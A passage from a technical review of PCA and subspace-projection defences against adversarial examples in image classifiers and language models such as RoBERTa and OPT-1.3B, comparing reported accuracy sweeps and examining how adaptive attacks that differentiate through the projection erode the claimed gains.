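This is smallest when αᵗ = L/(L + T), the Wiener factor applied to all the discarded components at once. For a single layer, the best penalty is c = L/T. In the five-component example, this gives c = 0.08 at r = 4, 0.29 at r = 3, 0.86 at r = 2 and 2.6 at r = 1. As Chen and colleagues observed, c should be larger when more of the signal lies outside the subspace.

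The same formula shows that the protection fades with depth. At r = 1, full projection gives an error of 5.79. A half-correction in one layer reduces this to 2.32, but after five such layers the error is 5.47. Keeping half of the outside part requires a penalty of c = 6.7 over five layers and c = 34 over 24 layers. A value of c that works in a shallow network therefore amounts to almost full projection in a deep one.

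The 2022 experiments used c = 0.001. In the linear model, each correction then removes 99.9% of the outside part, so such a small penalty can protect hardly any signal. In the 2021 experiments, the solver started from corrections of zero and ran for 5 to 50 iterations, and Chen and colleagues picked the number that performed best. Stopping early leaves the corrections smaller than those that would minimize the cost function, which probably has much the same effect as a larger c.

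As with the Wiener filter, an attacker can undo the benefit of a partial correction by making Qz point in the opposite direction to Qx. Adding (−1, 1) to the toy point (4, 2) gives (3, 3), which already lies in the subspace. The controller then makes no correction, so the squared error is 2 for every value of c.

### Curved surfaces and non-linear layers

The 2022 paper extends the theory to networks with non-linear layers and to data on a curved surface. Chen and colleagues replace the subspace with the plane tangent to the surface at the clean point, and split z into a part along that plane and a part orthogonal to it. For a perturbation of length ε, their bound on the error has one term proportional to ε, which comes from the linear theorem, and another proportional to ε², which accounts for the curvature of the layers and of the surface. The ε² term matters less for small perturbations.

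The bound holds only if ε is below a limit that depends on a sum of products over the layers. Each layer multiplies the curvature error from earlier layers by a factor that depends on that layer's stretch and curvature. If this factor is 1.5, for example, an error that arises at the first of 20 layers is about 2,200 times larger by the last, so the permitted ε is very small. The proof again assumes that every clean state lies exactly on its surface.

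In practice, the defender replaces each projection with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and rebuilds it. Chen and colleagues train these autoencoders to preserve the classifier's answers as well as to reconstruct clean states. An autoencoder can fit a curved surface, but unlike a linear projection it may change a state again when applied a second time, so a state it has just rebuilt can still have a reconstruction error. Accuracy on clean data depends heavily on the choice of autoencoder. For one ResNet-18, it was 92.8% with the best version Chen and colleagues tried and 83.0% with a less suitable one.

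### The version for language models

The iterative solver is slow for large networks. Processing 10,000 test inputs with the language model OPT-1.3B took 124 seconds without a defence and 757 seconds with the solver. In 2024, Chen and colleagues derived a closed-form solution that added less than a second.

They assume linear, orthogonal layers and minimise the total cost over all T layers. At layer t, the correction is u = −(1 − αₜ)Qx, with

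αₜ = c/(1 + ρₜ₊₁ + c)

The number ρₜ₊₁ represents the future cost of leaving an error in place. The defender computes it backwards from the last layer, starting with ρ_T = 0 and using

ρₜ = c(1 + ρₜ₊₁)/(1 + ρₜ₊₁ + c)

With c = 1 and five layers, the values of αₜ from first to last are 0.382, 0.382, 0.385, 0.4 and 0.5. The early corrections are stronger because an error left in an early layer adds to the controller's loss at every later layer. Together, the five corrections reduce the part of a perturbation outside the subspace to 1/89 of its length, compared with 1/32 when the controller treats each layer separately.

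The accompanying theorem has the same form as the one from 2021. The squared error is ‖Pz‖² plus ‖Qz‖² times the product of all the αₜ², and the proof again sets Qx to zero. The extended formula accounts for the lost signal here too if αᵗ is replaced with the product of the αₜ. This product is smaller than αᵗ for the same c, so planning ahead removes more of the perturbation but also more of the clean state.

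The full method uses three subspaces per layer, modelled on the proportional, integral and derivative (PID) terms of an industrial controller. The defender fits the proportional subspace to the hidden states, the integral subspace to their running sums and the derivative subspace to differences between consecutive states. In the closed form, the correction is a fixed matrix times the current state, so the sums and differences affect only which directions the correction removes. The reported experiments use only the proportional and derivative subspaces.

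When combining the three subspaces, Chen and colleagues assume that they are orthogonal to one another and conclude that the sum of the three Q matrices is an orthogonal projection. This doesn't follow, because the sum triples any direction orthogonal to all three subspaces and doubles any direction inside one of them. The conclusion would hold if the three discarded subspaces were orthogonal to one another, but at the first layer of OPT-1.3B each of these has 1,857 of the 2,048 dimensions, so they must overlap. The closed form is therefore a rule of thumb for the combination, though it is exact for the proportional subspace on its own, given the other assumptions.

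Their measurements also conflict with the assumption that layers are rotations. A rotation would preserve the number of dimensions needed to hold 99% of the variance, but in OPT-1.3B this number nearly tripled over the first six layers. The error that the subspaces detected in attacked inputs rose from 1.8 to 16.7 over the same layers, though it fell at some points.

Chen and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing its predicted error with the actual error in three models: DistilBERT (6 layers), RoBERTa-base (12) and RoBERTa-large (24). The table gives the absolute difference between the two for four attacks that replace words or characters in the input.

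| Attack | 6 layers | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 3.22 | 4.31 | 5.16 |
| PSO | 1.92 | 2.61 | 3.30 |
| TextBugger | 3.22 | 4.31 | 5.16 |
| TextFooler | 3.13 | 4.29 | 5.29 |

The gap grows with depth for every attack, although a model with four times as many layers has a gap only 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. The rows for A2T and TextBugger are identical to four decimal places in the original, so one of them is probably a copying error. Chen and colleagues don't give the size of the actual errors, so a gap of 5 could be a small fraction of the total or most of it. They attribute the gap's growth to the assumptions of linearity and orthogonality. The omission of lost signal could also contribute, because the corrections remove more signal with each layer. The three models differ in more than depth, so the table can't separate these causes.

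They also compared the closed form with the iterative solver, which needs neither assumption. The two performed similarly when the subspaces held 99% of the variance, but the closed form generally did worse at 85%. Chen and colleagues suggest that linearising the model's actual layers and solving the control problem for those would give a better solution.

Researchers have since done this for activation steering, which means adding vectors to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, 2025) shows that popular steering methods correspond to proportional control, and adds the integral and derivative terms. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) approximates each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change at a typical state. The paper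 found that this approximation is accurate across several language models, and that a layer's Jacobians are similar for different inputs. A defender could therefore compute the corrections once and reuse them.

This supports the assumption that layers are approximately linear, but not that they are rotations. The method of Skifstad and colleagues doesn't need layers to be rotations, because it uses measured Jacobians. A projection defence built the same way would predict more accurately how errors spread from layer to layer. It would still lose signal, because an objective based on ‖Q(x + u)‖² penalises clean detail outside the subspace as heavily as a perturbation.

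## What happens in experiments when the number of components changes?

To find the best number of components, a defender needs to know how an attack's energy is spread over them. Researchers have measured this spread and have also recorded how accuracy changes as they vary the number of components. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2024 and uses models that are small by current standards.

### Removing components from a single image

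In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019), Jere and colleagues removed components from attacked photographs one at a time until the network's top answer changed. They treated the 224 rows of an ImageNet photograph as separate data points, which gives each image 224 components of its own. They removed the weakest components first, rebuilding the image and running the network again after each removal. They recorded the number of components k and the network's confidence p when the top answer first changed.

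The experiments covered three networks and three attacks, with 100 attacked images for each of the nine combinations. The values of k and p for attacked images were mostly separate from those for clean images. A detector trained on one combination was right 94.8% of the time on that combination, and the average across all combinations was 93.4%.

The value of k depends partly on where the perturbation lies and partly on how far the network's score for the wrong answer exceeds its scores for the others. If that margin is small, removing almost any component may change the answer. We therefore can't use high detection rates to infer how the perturbation's energy is distributed.

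Gupte and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with 500 images and a ResNet-18 network, and described the earlier results as "highly optimistic". A simple linear detector was 99% accurate on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and between 58.5% and 84.5% accurate on the other attacks.

They then turned the procedure into a defence that removes components one at a time and returns the first answer that differs from the network's original one, so it effectively runs a separate sweep for every image. The table gives the share of attacked images for which this answer was correct. The last column gives the share for a simpler rule that takes the network's second choice on the full image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes many small steps within a size limit, and DeepFool repeatedly steps towards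 the nearest decision boundary. The settings are not comparable between attacks.

| Attack | Setting | First changed answer | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 100% | 96.4% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 41.9% | 6.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.1 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
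| Fast gradient sign | 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Gupte and colleagues attribute the perfect score to how the Carlini-Wagner attack works. It stops just past the decision boundary, so the correct class usually still has the second-highest score, and a slight loss of detail moves the image back across the boundary. A small random change might work nearly as well. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step that raises the scores of many wrong classes, and removing components rarely restores the right one. This explanation is incomplete, because DeepFool also searches for a small perturbation and the defence corrected fewer than half of its images. On a second network, VGG-11, the success rate against the Carlini-Wagner attack fell to 83.4%.

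The table also leaves out the errors the defence causes on clean images. The defence always returns an answer other than the network's first, so each false alarm on a correctly classified image produces an error. A defender would need a very reliable detector, which Gupte and colleagues had only for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### How a perturbation divides among the components

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a dissertation, measures the distribution directly. It tests twelve networks that classify small colour photographs or house numbers. For each network, it uses a version of DeepFool to find a point on the decision boundary near each of 10,000 images, then decomposes the difference between the image and that point into the principal components of the whole dataset.

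The components holding the first 70% of the clean variance carried less than about 1% of the perturbation. Those holding the next 29% carried the most per component, with sharp spikes on some of them. The remaining components each carried little, but there are so many that together they carried between 40% and 80% of the perturbation, depending on the network and dataset.

These figures are shares of the summed absolute coordinates, after rescaling each perturbation so that its largest coordinate is 1. The error identity uses squared coordinates, which give more weight to large values. If a perturbation has one coordinate of 10 and a hundred coordinates of 1, the coordinate of 10 accounts for 9% of the absolute sum but 50% of the energy (the sum of squares). The last components' share of the energy is therefore probably lower than their 40% to 80% share of the absolute sum, and the middle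 components' share is correspondingly higher.

The small share of attack energy on the first components is also weak evidence that attacks favour the later ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so random noise would put only about 1% of its energy on any 31 components. If about 31 components hold 70% of the variance, attacks put no smaller a share of their energy on them than noise would. The CIFAR-10 gradients that Li and colleagues measured are stronger evidence, because they had only about half as much of their squared length in the top 300 components as a random direction would.

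The result about the middle components matters most to a defender. A projection that keeps 99% of the variance keeps all of these components, so between 20% and 60% of the perturbation remains by the dissertation's measure. Keeping only 70% of the variance would remove nearly all of the perturbation, but also 30% of the clean variance. If accuracy under attack depends on how much of each is removed, it should first rise and then fall as the subspace shrinks below the 99% level.

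Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacks stand out most on the very last components, which seems to conflict with these measurements, but they whitened the images first and the dissertation did not. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) explains why this matters. If the perturbation is independent of the image, it raises the variance along component i from λᵢ to at most λᵢ + τᵢ. Adding 0.01 to a variance of 16 makes no visible difference, but adding it to a variance of 0.001 multiplies the variance by 11. A component can therefore be excellent for detection even if it contains very little of the attack.

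The two measurements also differed in perturbation strength. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept an attacked image only if the network gave a randomly chosen wrong class a probability above 50%. The dissertation's perturbations end at the decision boundary, so they are about as short as a successful attack can be.

Perturbations are unevenly distributed across components in hidden layers too. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied PCA to the changes that attacks cause in the hidden layers of vision networks. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components accounted for half of the variance of these changes, and between 7.6% and 58.3% accounted for nine-tenths. These are components of the perturbation, and the analysis does not measure how far they overlap with the components of clean data, which a defender also needs to know.

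### Language models at four levels of explained variance

The most informative sweep is in the 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, who projected the hidden states of three language models at every layer. They fitted subspaces that kept 99%, 95%, 90% and 85% of the variance and measured accuracy on SNLI. In this dataset, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Of the four attacks, TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms until the answer changes, was the most damaging on two of the models and level with TextBugger on the third.

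The table gives accuracy in per cent with the closed-form correction.

| Model and test | Undefended | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, clean | 92.39 | 91.98 | 86.50 | 66.40 | 44.54 |
| RoBERTa-large, TextFooler | 26.43 | 36.92 | 48.79 | 47.09 | 40.47 |
| RoBERTa-base, clean | 90.87 | 90.10 | 85.09 | 64.60 | 40.02 |
| RoBERTa-base, TextFooler | 27.03 | 37.18 | 47.16 | 41.40 | 35.76 |
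| DistilBERT, clean | 87.23 | 85.88 | 68.92 | 34.24 | 34.28 |
| DistilBERT, TextFooler | 24.69 | 40.28 | 49.05 | 34.37 | 34.28 |

Accuracy under attack peaks at the 95% setting for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and attack, including all three models under TextFooler. The exception is DistilBERT under A2T, the mildest attack, which peaks at the 99% setting. Only four settings were tested, so the true peaks could lie anywhere between 90% and 99%.

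The error identity predicts a curve of this shape, and its two terms can be roughly separated using the figures for RoBERTa-large. Clean accuracy, which falls at every step, reflects the lost signal. The gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack reflects the surviving perturbation, and it shrinks from 66 points without a defence to 55, 38, 19 and 4 as the subspace gets smaller. Between 99% and 95%, the gap narrows by 17 points and clean accuracy falls by 5, so accuracy under attack rises. Between 90% and 85%, the gap narrows by 15 points but clean accuracy falls by 22, so accuracy under attack falls.

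The differences between attacks also fit this explanation. Moving from 95% to 90% lowers RoBERTa-large's score by 12.5 points under A2T, 7.0 under PSO, 6.2 under TextBugger and 1.7 under TextFooler. The same order ranks the attacks from least to most damaging on the undefended model. A smaller subspace loses the same signal whichever attack the model faces, but a stronger attack leaves more perturbation to remove, so shrinking the subspace lowers the score less.

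Still, the sweep does not test the identity directly, because Chen and colleagues report accuracy at each setting but not the lengths of Qx and Pz. The gap could also narrow because a model that has lost most of its information gives nearly the same answer to every input, so an attacker can't change much. In an extreme case, DistilBERT at 85% scores exactly 34.28% on clean text and under all four attacks, which suggests that it gives one fixed answer.

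### Were the attacks aimed at the defended model?

Chen and colleagues don't say whether they ran the attacks against the defended model, but their figures suggest that they didn't. With 90% of the variance, DistilBERT scores 34.24% on clean text and 36.24% under TextBugger. Someone attacking the defended model would have no reason to turn wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy. It can easily exceed it if Chen and colleagues tested the defended model on texts that had been altered to fool the undefended one.

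Different test examples are unlikely to explain the difference between the two scores, because a fixed answer would score slightly differently on different samples, and the five scores at 85% are identical. The attacks were therefore probably oblivious, and the gains in the table are best read as upper estimates of the protection against an informed attacker. The peak might also move, because an informed attacker would put more of the perturbation inside the subspace.

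### The cost of a smaller subspace

Whether the peak is worth reaching depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a fraction q of all inputs are TextFooler attacks and the rest are clean. For RoBERTa-large, keeping 95% of the variance instead of 99% lowers clean accuracy by 5.48 points and raises accuracy under attack by 11.87. The smaller subspace gives more correct answers overall only if

11.87q > 5.48(1 − q)

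which requires q to be above 32%. For DistilBERT the threshold is 66%. By the same calculation, the 99% subspace is better than no defence once attacks make up more than about 4% of inputs for RoBERTa-large and 8% for DistilBERT. A defender who expects few attacks should therefore keep a larger subspace than the peak suggests, unless errors under attack are much more costly than ordinary ones.

Results vary widely between models even when the 99% rule is fixed, as it is in all the main experiments. There, the defence raised accuracy under TextFooler by 1.9 points for BERT-large, 10.9 for RoBERTa-large, 17.0 for DistilBERT and 28.1 for OPT-1.3B, while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The gain was largest for the model that TextFooler had damaged most, and smallest for BERT-large, which kept 56% accuracy under attack without any defence.

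The defence helped much less on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead language models. RoBERTa-large gained 1.1 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.1. These questions are ordinary but difficult sentences, so there is little reason to expect their hidden states to lie outside the subspace of clean text.

### The iterative solver

Chen and colleagues ran the same sweep with the slower iterative solver, which adjusts the corrections for each input. Its accuracy changes more gradually.

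| Model and test | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, clean | 92.11 | 91.68 | 90.53 | 86.52 |
| RoBERTa-large, TextFooler | 32.27 | 37.14 | 41.43 | 41.97 |
| RoBERTa-base, clean | 90.59 | 89.63 | 85.82 | 76.71 |
| RoBERTa-base, TextFooler | 33.47 | 42.79 | 46.60 | 45.49 |
| DistilBERT, clean | 86.52 | 80.21 | 54.06 | 46.75 |
| DistilBERT, TextFooler | 36.13 | 46.69 | 39.56 | 40.80 |

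Under TextFooler, the peak stays at 95% for DistilBERT but moves to 90% for RoBERTa-base. For RoBERTa-large, accuracy is still rising slightly as the setting falls to 85%, so its peak may be lower than that. The solver probably makes smaller corrections than the closed form, which would preserve more of both the clean signal and the perturbation at any given setting. The subspace would then have to be smaller to remove as much of the attack.

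At 85%, the solver beats the closed form on every test, but a defender can choose a different percentage for each method. On RoBERTa-large, the solver at 85% and the closed form at 95% have almost the same clean accuracy (86.52% and 86.50%), but under TextFooler the closed form scores 48.79% and the solver 41.97%. On RoBERTa-base, the best settings of the two methods are nearly equal in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Some solver settings give a combination of the two that none of the closed form's four settings matches on both. For example, the solver at 95% scores 80.21% on clean text and 46.69% under attack on DistilBERT, and 89.63% and 42.79% on RoBERTa-base.

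### How many dimensions the percentages represent

Chen and colleagues list the number of dimensions, out of 2,048, only for the first six layers of OPT-1.3B at 99%. Their table covers both subspaces they used in the experiments, one for the states and one for the differences between consecutive states.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 191 | 148 | 224 | 337 | 451 | 549 |
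| Differences | 191 | 355 | 1,001 | 1,352 | 1,494 | 1,535 |

By the sixth layer, the difference subspace has 75% of the dimensions of the full space, so projecting onto it would remove only a quarter of the energy of random noise. Adding it still helped on DistilBERT, where accuracy under TextFooler was 24.7% with no defence, 36.8% with the states' subspace alone and 41.7% with both subspaces. On RoBERTa-large, adding the difference subspace raised accuracy by less than a point. Most of the gain therefore comes from ordinary projection of the states, so the sweep is a reasonable test of that simpler defence.

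The percentages reported by Chen and colleagues may understate how much variance their subspaces hold. They write that they measured variance by accumulating singular values, but variance is proportional to the square of a singular value, so the percentages are too low if they didn't square the values first. In the five-component example from earlier, the variances are 16, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04, so the singular values are proportional to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The first three components hold 91% of the sum of the singular values but 98.6% of the variance. A defender who copied the 95% setting using true variance might then choose a much smaller subspace and lose far more clean accuracy.

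### Classifiers trained behind the projection

In the language-model sweep, projection altered the states given to a classifier that was already trained. In *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022) instead trained a new network for each number of components, with the projection fixed as its first layer. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images each have 784 pixels, and networks with zero, one, two or four hidden layers.

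| Variance kept | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST components | 16 | 23 | 34 | 53 | 103 | 281 | 458 |
| Fashion-MNIST components | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 65 | 319 | 619 |

The 281 components that account for 99% of the variance on MNIST are fewer than the 331 that Bhagoji and colleagues kept. Al-Najjar and Megyeri don't mention subtracting the mean image before computing the components. If they didn't subtract it, the average image counts as variance and the first component captures most of it. That would explain both the lower number and how two components can account for 75% of the variance of Fashion-MNIST.

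Al-Najjar and Megyeri used adaptive attacks that took 100 steps and restarted from ten random points. They limited the attacks in the ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 norm, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Among networks trained on clean images, those with PCA were more robust than the alternatives under all three limits. They report a "sweet spot" in the number of components, most visible on Fashion-MNIST, and warn that an arbitrary choice might give poor robustness. They show the accuracies only as curves and don't state where the peak lies.

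Al-Najjar and Megyeri compared PCA with two other first layers of the same width, one with random weights and one learned during training. Neither was as robust as PCA, even though both cut the number of dimensions equally, so the benefit comes from the directions that PCA selects. With very few components, the learned layer had the best clean accuracy, but this advantage faded in networks with more hidden layers.

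The error identity explains only why robustness falls when the subspace is larger than at this peak. For a retrained classifier, only the surviving perturbation counts as error, so the smallest subspace should be the most robust. The fall in robustness at small sizes must come from lost information, as in the earlier example with four components, where robust accuracy was highest when two were kept.

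Al-Najjar and Megyeri also trained networks on images attacked under an ℓ∞ limit. PCA still improved these networks' robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but had little effect on their robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. The projection seems to help most against attacks that the network was not trained on.

### A learned subspace in BERT

A much smaller subspace can be enough at the end of a network. In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied the vector that the language model BERT passes to its final classifier. They projected this vector onto the top principal components of clean examples from SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. Accuracy was high even with very few components, and the projection made the model more robust to the TextFooler attack. Projecting onto the components of attacked examples did not improve robustness.

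Zheng and colleagues explain this by the singular values. The singular values of clean vectors and of perturbations both fall off quickly, while those of attacked vectors, which are sums of the two, fall off more slowly. They infer that clean vectors and perturbations occupy separate low-dimensional subspaces with little overlap. The inference is plausible but indirect, because singular values show the size of a subspace but not its orientation. Some overlap must exist, since they also found that projection reduces the effect of attacks without eliminating it.

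The proposed defence learns the subspace during training. One linear layer compresses the vector to r numbers, a second expands it again, and training penalises reconstruction error. A further penalty discourages statistical dependence between the part of the vector that the layers keep and the part they discard. PCA makes these two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other non-linearly.

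When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, r, both accuracy and robustness peaked between 5 and 10. Above 10, accuracy stopped improving and robustness declined. They also give exact figures for four sizes on SST-2, where the undefended model scored 92.1% on clean text and 6.1% under the TextFooler attack. The second design in the table adds a non-linear step between the two layers.

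| Dimensions | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, clean | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Linear, under attack | 26.4% | 31.1% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Non-linear, clean | 92.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| Non-linear, under attack | 17.1% | 27.7% | 24.5% | 18.4% |

Both designs are most robust at five dimensions, although the differences among the larger linear subspaces are small enough to be chance. Clean accuracy barely changes, so three dimensions already contain nearly all the information the classifier needs. The error identity therefore predicts the later decline in robustness well, because each added dimension restores almost no useful signal but still lets through some of the perturbation. The identity doesn't explain the lower robustness at three dimensions as easily. That might arise because training has to find the subspace as well as use it.

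The best subspace for the vector at the end of the network has far fewer dimensions than the hundreds used for OPT-1.3B's hidden layers. This is probably because this vector only has to separate two classes of review, whereas the states in earlier layers describe every word of the text, and later layers still depend on that detail.

The attacks in this study targeted the defended model. TextFooler repeatedly queries the model it attacks, and Zheng and colleagues report that on SST-2 it made an average of 167 queries per review against the full defence, compared with 91 against the undefended model. Attacking the defended model is a stricter test than reusing old attacks, although TextFooler doesn't use the subspace itself.

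The full method, which also trains on attacked examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.1% to 46.3% on SST-2 and from 5.3% to 78.6% on longer film reviews from IMDB. Zheng and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the projection, but this is less clear from their own comparison of versions with parts of the method removed. The table gives each version's accuracy under TextFooler. AGNews is a set of news articles, and the SST-2 figure for the full method is slightly lower in the table than in their main results.

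| Version | IMDB | AGNews | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |
| Without attacked training examples | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Without the independence penalty | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Without the projection | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |

The last row is adversarial training alone. Adding the projection without the independence penalty raises accuracy by 6.6 points on IMDB and 4.1 on AGNews, but lowers it by 2.9 on SST-2. Adding the penalty then raises accuracy by a further 37.3, 12.0 and 17.1 points respectively. The penalty needs the projection because it compares what the projection keeps with what it discards, but most of the gain over adversarial training comes only when training also controls which information the subspace contains.

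## Does the gain survive an attacker who knows the subspace?

An attacker who knows the subspace can include the projection in the attack, and most of the gain then usually disappears. In tests on handwritten digits, linear classifiers and fully connected networks kept part of the gain, but convolutional networks gained nothing. Closed-loop control, which corrects hidden states as well as the input, lost nearly all of its apparent benefit on small colour photographs.

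### Attacking through the projection

Because the projection acts as one more linear layer, the gradient of the defended loss with respect to z is Pg, where g is the undefended network's gradient at the projected point. An adaptive attack repeats four steps:

1. Project the current input.
2. Run the network on the result and compute g.
3. Multiply g by P.
4. Move the input a small step along Pg, and shorten the total perturbation if it exceeds the limit.

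The defence adds only two matrix multiplications to each round of the attack. Under an ℓ2 limit, every step lies inside the subspace, so the projection P leaves the perturbation z unchanged (Pz = z).

The toy example shows how much a test with an oblivious attacker can overstate the gain in robustness. Suppose a classifier has weights (3, −1) and gives the centred point (4, 2) a score of 10. An attacker needs a perturbation of length 3.16 to bring the score to zero. After projection onto the diagonal, the score is 6 and the effective weights Pw are (1, 1). An oblivious attacker still pushes against (3, −1) and now needs a length of 9.49, three times as much. An adaptive attacker pushes against (1, 1) and needs only 4.24, so the real gain over the undefended classifier is 34%.

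Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern with another linear defence, which blurs an image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square. Blurring corrected 80% of the digits they had perturbed without accounting for it. When they treated the blur as an extra layer of the network and attacked the whole, successful perturbations were on average no longer than with no defence.

### Projected digits: the 2017 exchange

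Bhagoji and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it. They projected the training data onto the leading components, trained a new classifier on the result and computed attacks through both the projection and the classifier. They reported that the defence roughly halved attack success and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points.

The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that an attacker could turn into errors. The phone data are 561 measurements from smartphone sensors, which the classifier uses to recognise activities such as walking or sitting. The network is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

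| Classifier | Components | Attack | ℓ2 limit | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | 80 | Oblivious | 0.5 | 99% | 2% |
| Linear, MNIST | 80 | Adaptive | 0.5 | 99% | 19.8% |
| Linear, phone data | 70 | Adaptive | 0.5 | 77.3% | 48.3% |
| Network, MNIST | 40 | Adaptive, one gradient step | 1.0 | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| Network, MNIST | 40 | Adaptive, Carlini-Wagner | 1.0 | 65% | 29.5% |
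| Network, MNIST | 40 | Adaptive, Carlini-Wagner | 1.5 | 90% | 63.8% |

"Halving" fairly describes the middle of this range. The defence did much better for the linear classifier on MNIST and worse for the network under the strongest attack, which still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time at a limit of 1.5.

The linear results also fit the earlier calculation that testing with an oblivious attacker gives roughly the square of the real gain. An oblivious attacker needed a perturbation 25 times as long as before to cause errors on 60% of the digits, and an adaptive attacker needed one 6 times as long. The match is only approximate because Bhagoji and colleagues retrained the classifier, while the calculation assumes fixed weights.

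They traced the large gain to the linear classifier's weights, which were large on many components with very little variance. Dropping these components lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on MNIST by 0.9 points, from 91.5% to 90.6%. (The paper's summary table gives 0.22 points, which is the figure for the neural network with 80 components.) Accuracy fell by 0.8 points for the network with 40 components and by 2.3 points on the phone data.

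They also tried a softer version called anti-whitening, which multiplies each component by a power of its variance before training. The classifier can still use weak components, but only with very large weights. When they multiplied each component by its variance, the single-step attack with a limit of 1.5 succeeded 34.4% of the time, compared with 39.2% for projection onto 40 components. Clean accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 96.7% for projection. With a limit of 1.0, the two versions were about equal.

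Carlini and Wagner tested an earlier version of the defence in the same year. They trained 26 fully connected networks of the same design, each keeping between 9 and 784 components, and searched for the shortest perturbation that made each network give a chosen wrong answer. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack, requiring perturbations nearly three times as long as those for the network with all 784.

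They then compared it with an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Attacks on this undefended network needed an average ℓ2 length of 2.05. The 25-component network was easier to attack, so attacks on the fully connected network with all 784 components must have needed an average length below about 0.7. The convolutional network was also more accurate on clean digits, at over 99%, compared with 97% or higher for the fully connected networks with more than 25 components. A defender who changed the architecture instead would therefore have had better robustness and accuracy.

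Carlini and Wagner also tested whether projection could make a convolutional network even more robust. They projected each digit, mapped it back to an image and trained the network on the results. Clean accuracy was 99% with at least 25 components, but the network was no harder to attack than one trained on the original images.

The two papers disagree mainly about how much the measured gains matter. Both found a real benefit for fully connected networks, as did adaptive tests by Al-Najjar and Megyeri five years later. Bhagoji and colleagues also acknowledged that a convolutional network gained only marginally, and suggested that projection removes local detail that such networks need. They argued that a defence succeeds if it forces an attacker to use a larger perturbation, even if the attack still works. Carlini and Wagner objected that a standard network already requires a larger perturbation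 than the defended one.

The difference may also come from the empty border of MNIST images. In a fully connected network, the weights on those pixels keep their random starting values. A convolutional network uses the same filters across the whole image, so training on the strokes in the middle also changes how it responds to the border. The convolutional network may therefore have fewer of the useless sensitivities that projection removes. Neither paper tested this explanation.

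### Closed-loop control and its re-evaluation

Chen and colleagues reported much larger gains in 2021 on CIFAR-10, using a PCA subspace at several points in a 20-layer residual network. The next table gives accuracy without and with control. Perturbation limits are in the ℓ∞ norm on the 0-to-255 scale, and the on-surface attack looks for perturbations that stay close to the surface the clean data occupy. Control reduced clean accuracy by 4 points.

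| Attack | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 21% → 56% | 11% → 40% | 8% → 20% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% → 50% | 0% → 31% | 0% → 11% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8% → 75% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 76% |
| On-surface | 24% → 79% | 5% → 78% | 1% → 78% |

The Carlini-Wagner row barely changes with the limit, probably because that attack rarely makes use of a higher limit. PGD uses the full limit, and the defence's accuracy falls quickly as the limit grows. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD with a limit of 2 rose from 0% to 17% and clean accuracy fell from 69% to 60%.

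Chen and colleagues also compared control at every layer with projecting only the input, using the same kind of subspace. On CIFAR-10, control was 3 points less accurate on clean images but 43, 35 and 25 points more accurate under PGD at the three limits. These results can't come from the network in the table above, which scored 11% at a limit of 8, because a 25-point advantage would leave input projection with an accuracy of −14%. They must come from another network or set-up, so it is hard to know how much of the advantage would remain in the main experiment.

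All of these attacks targeted the network without its controller. Chen and colleagues argued that an informed attack would be impractical. To evade the controller completely, a perturbation would have to leave no reconstruction error at any layer, and they thought finding one might require searching backwards through the network with an extremely large amount of computation.

Croce and colleagues rejected this argument in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, a 2022 study of nine defences that adjust themselves to each input. They pointed out that an attacker doesn't need to evade the controller, because the network may still answer wrongly after a correction. The attacker doesn't need exact gradients either, because backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards and computes the gradients with a simpler function.

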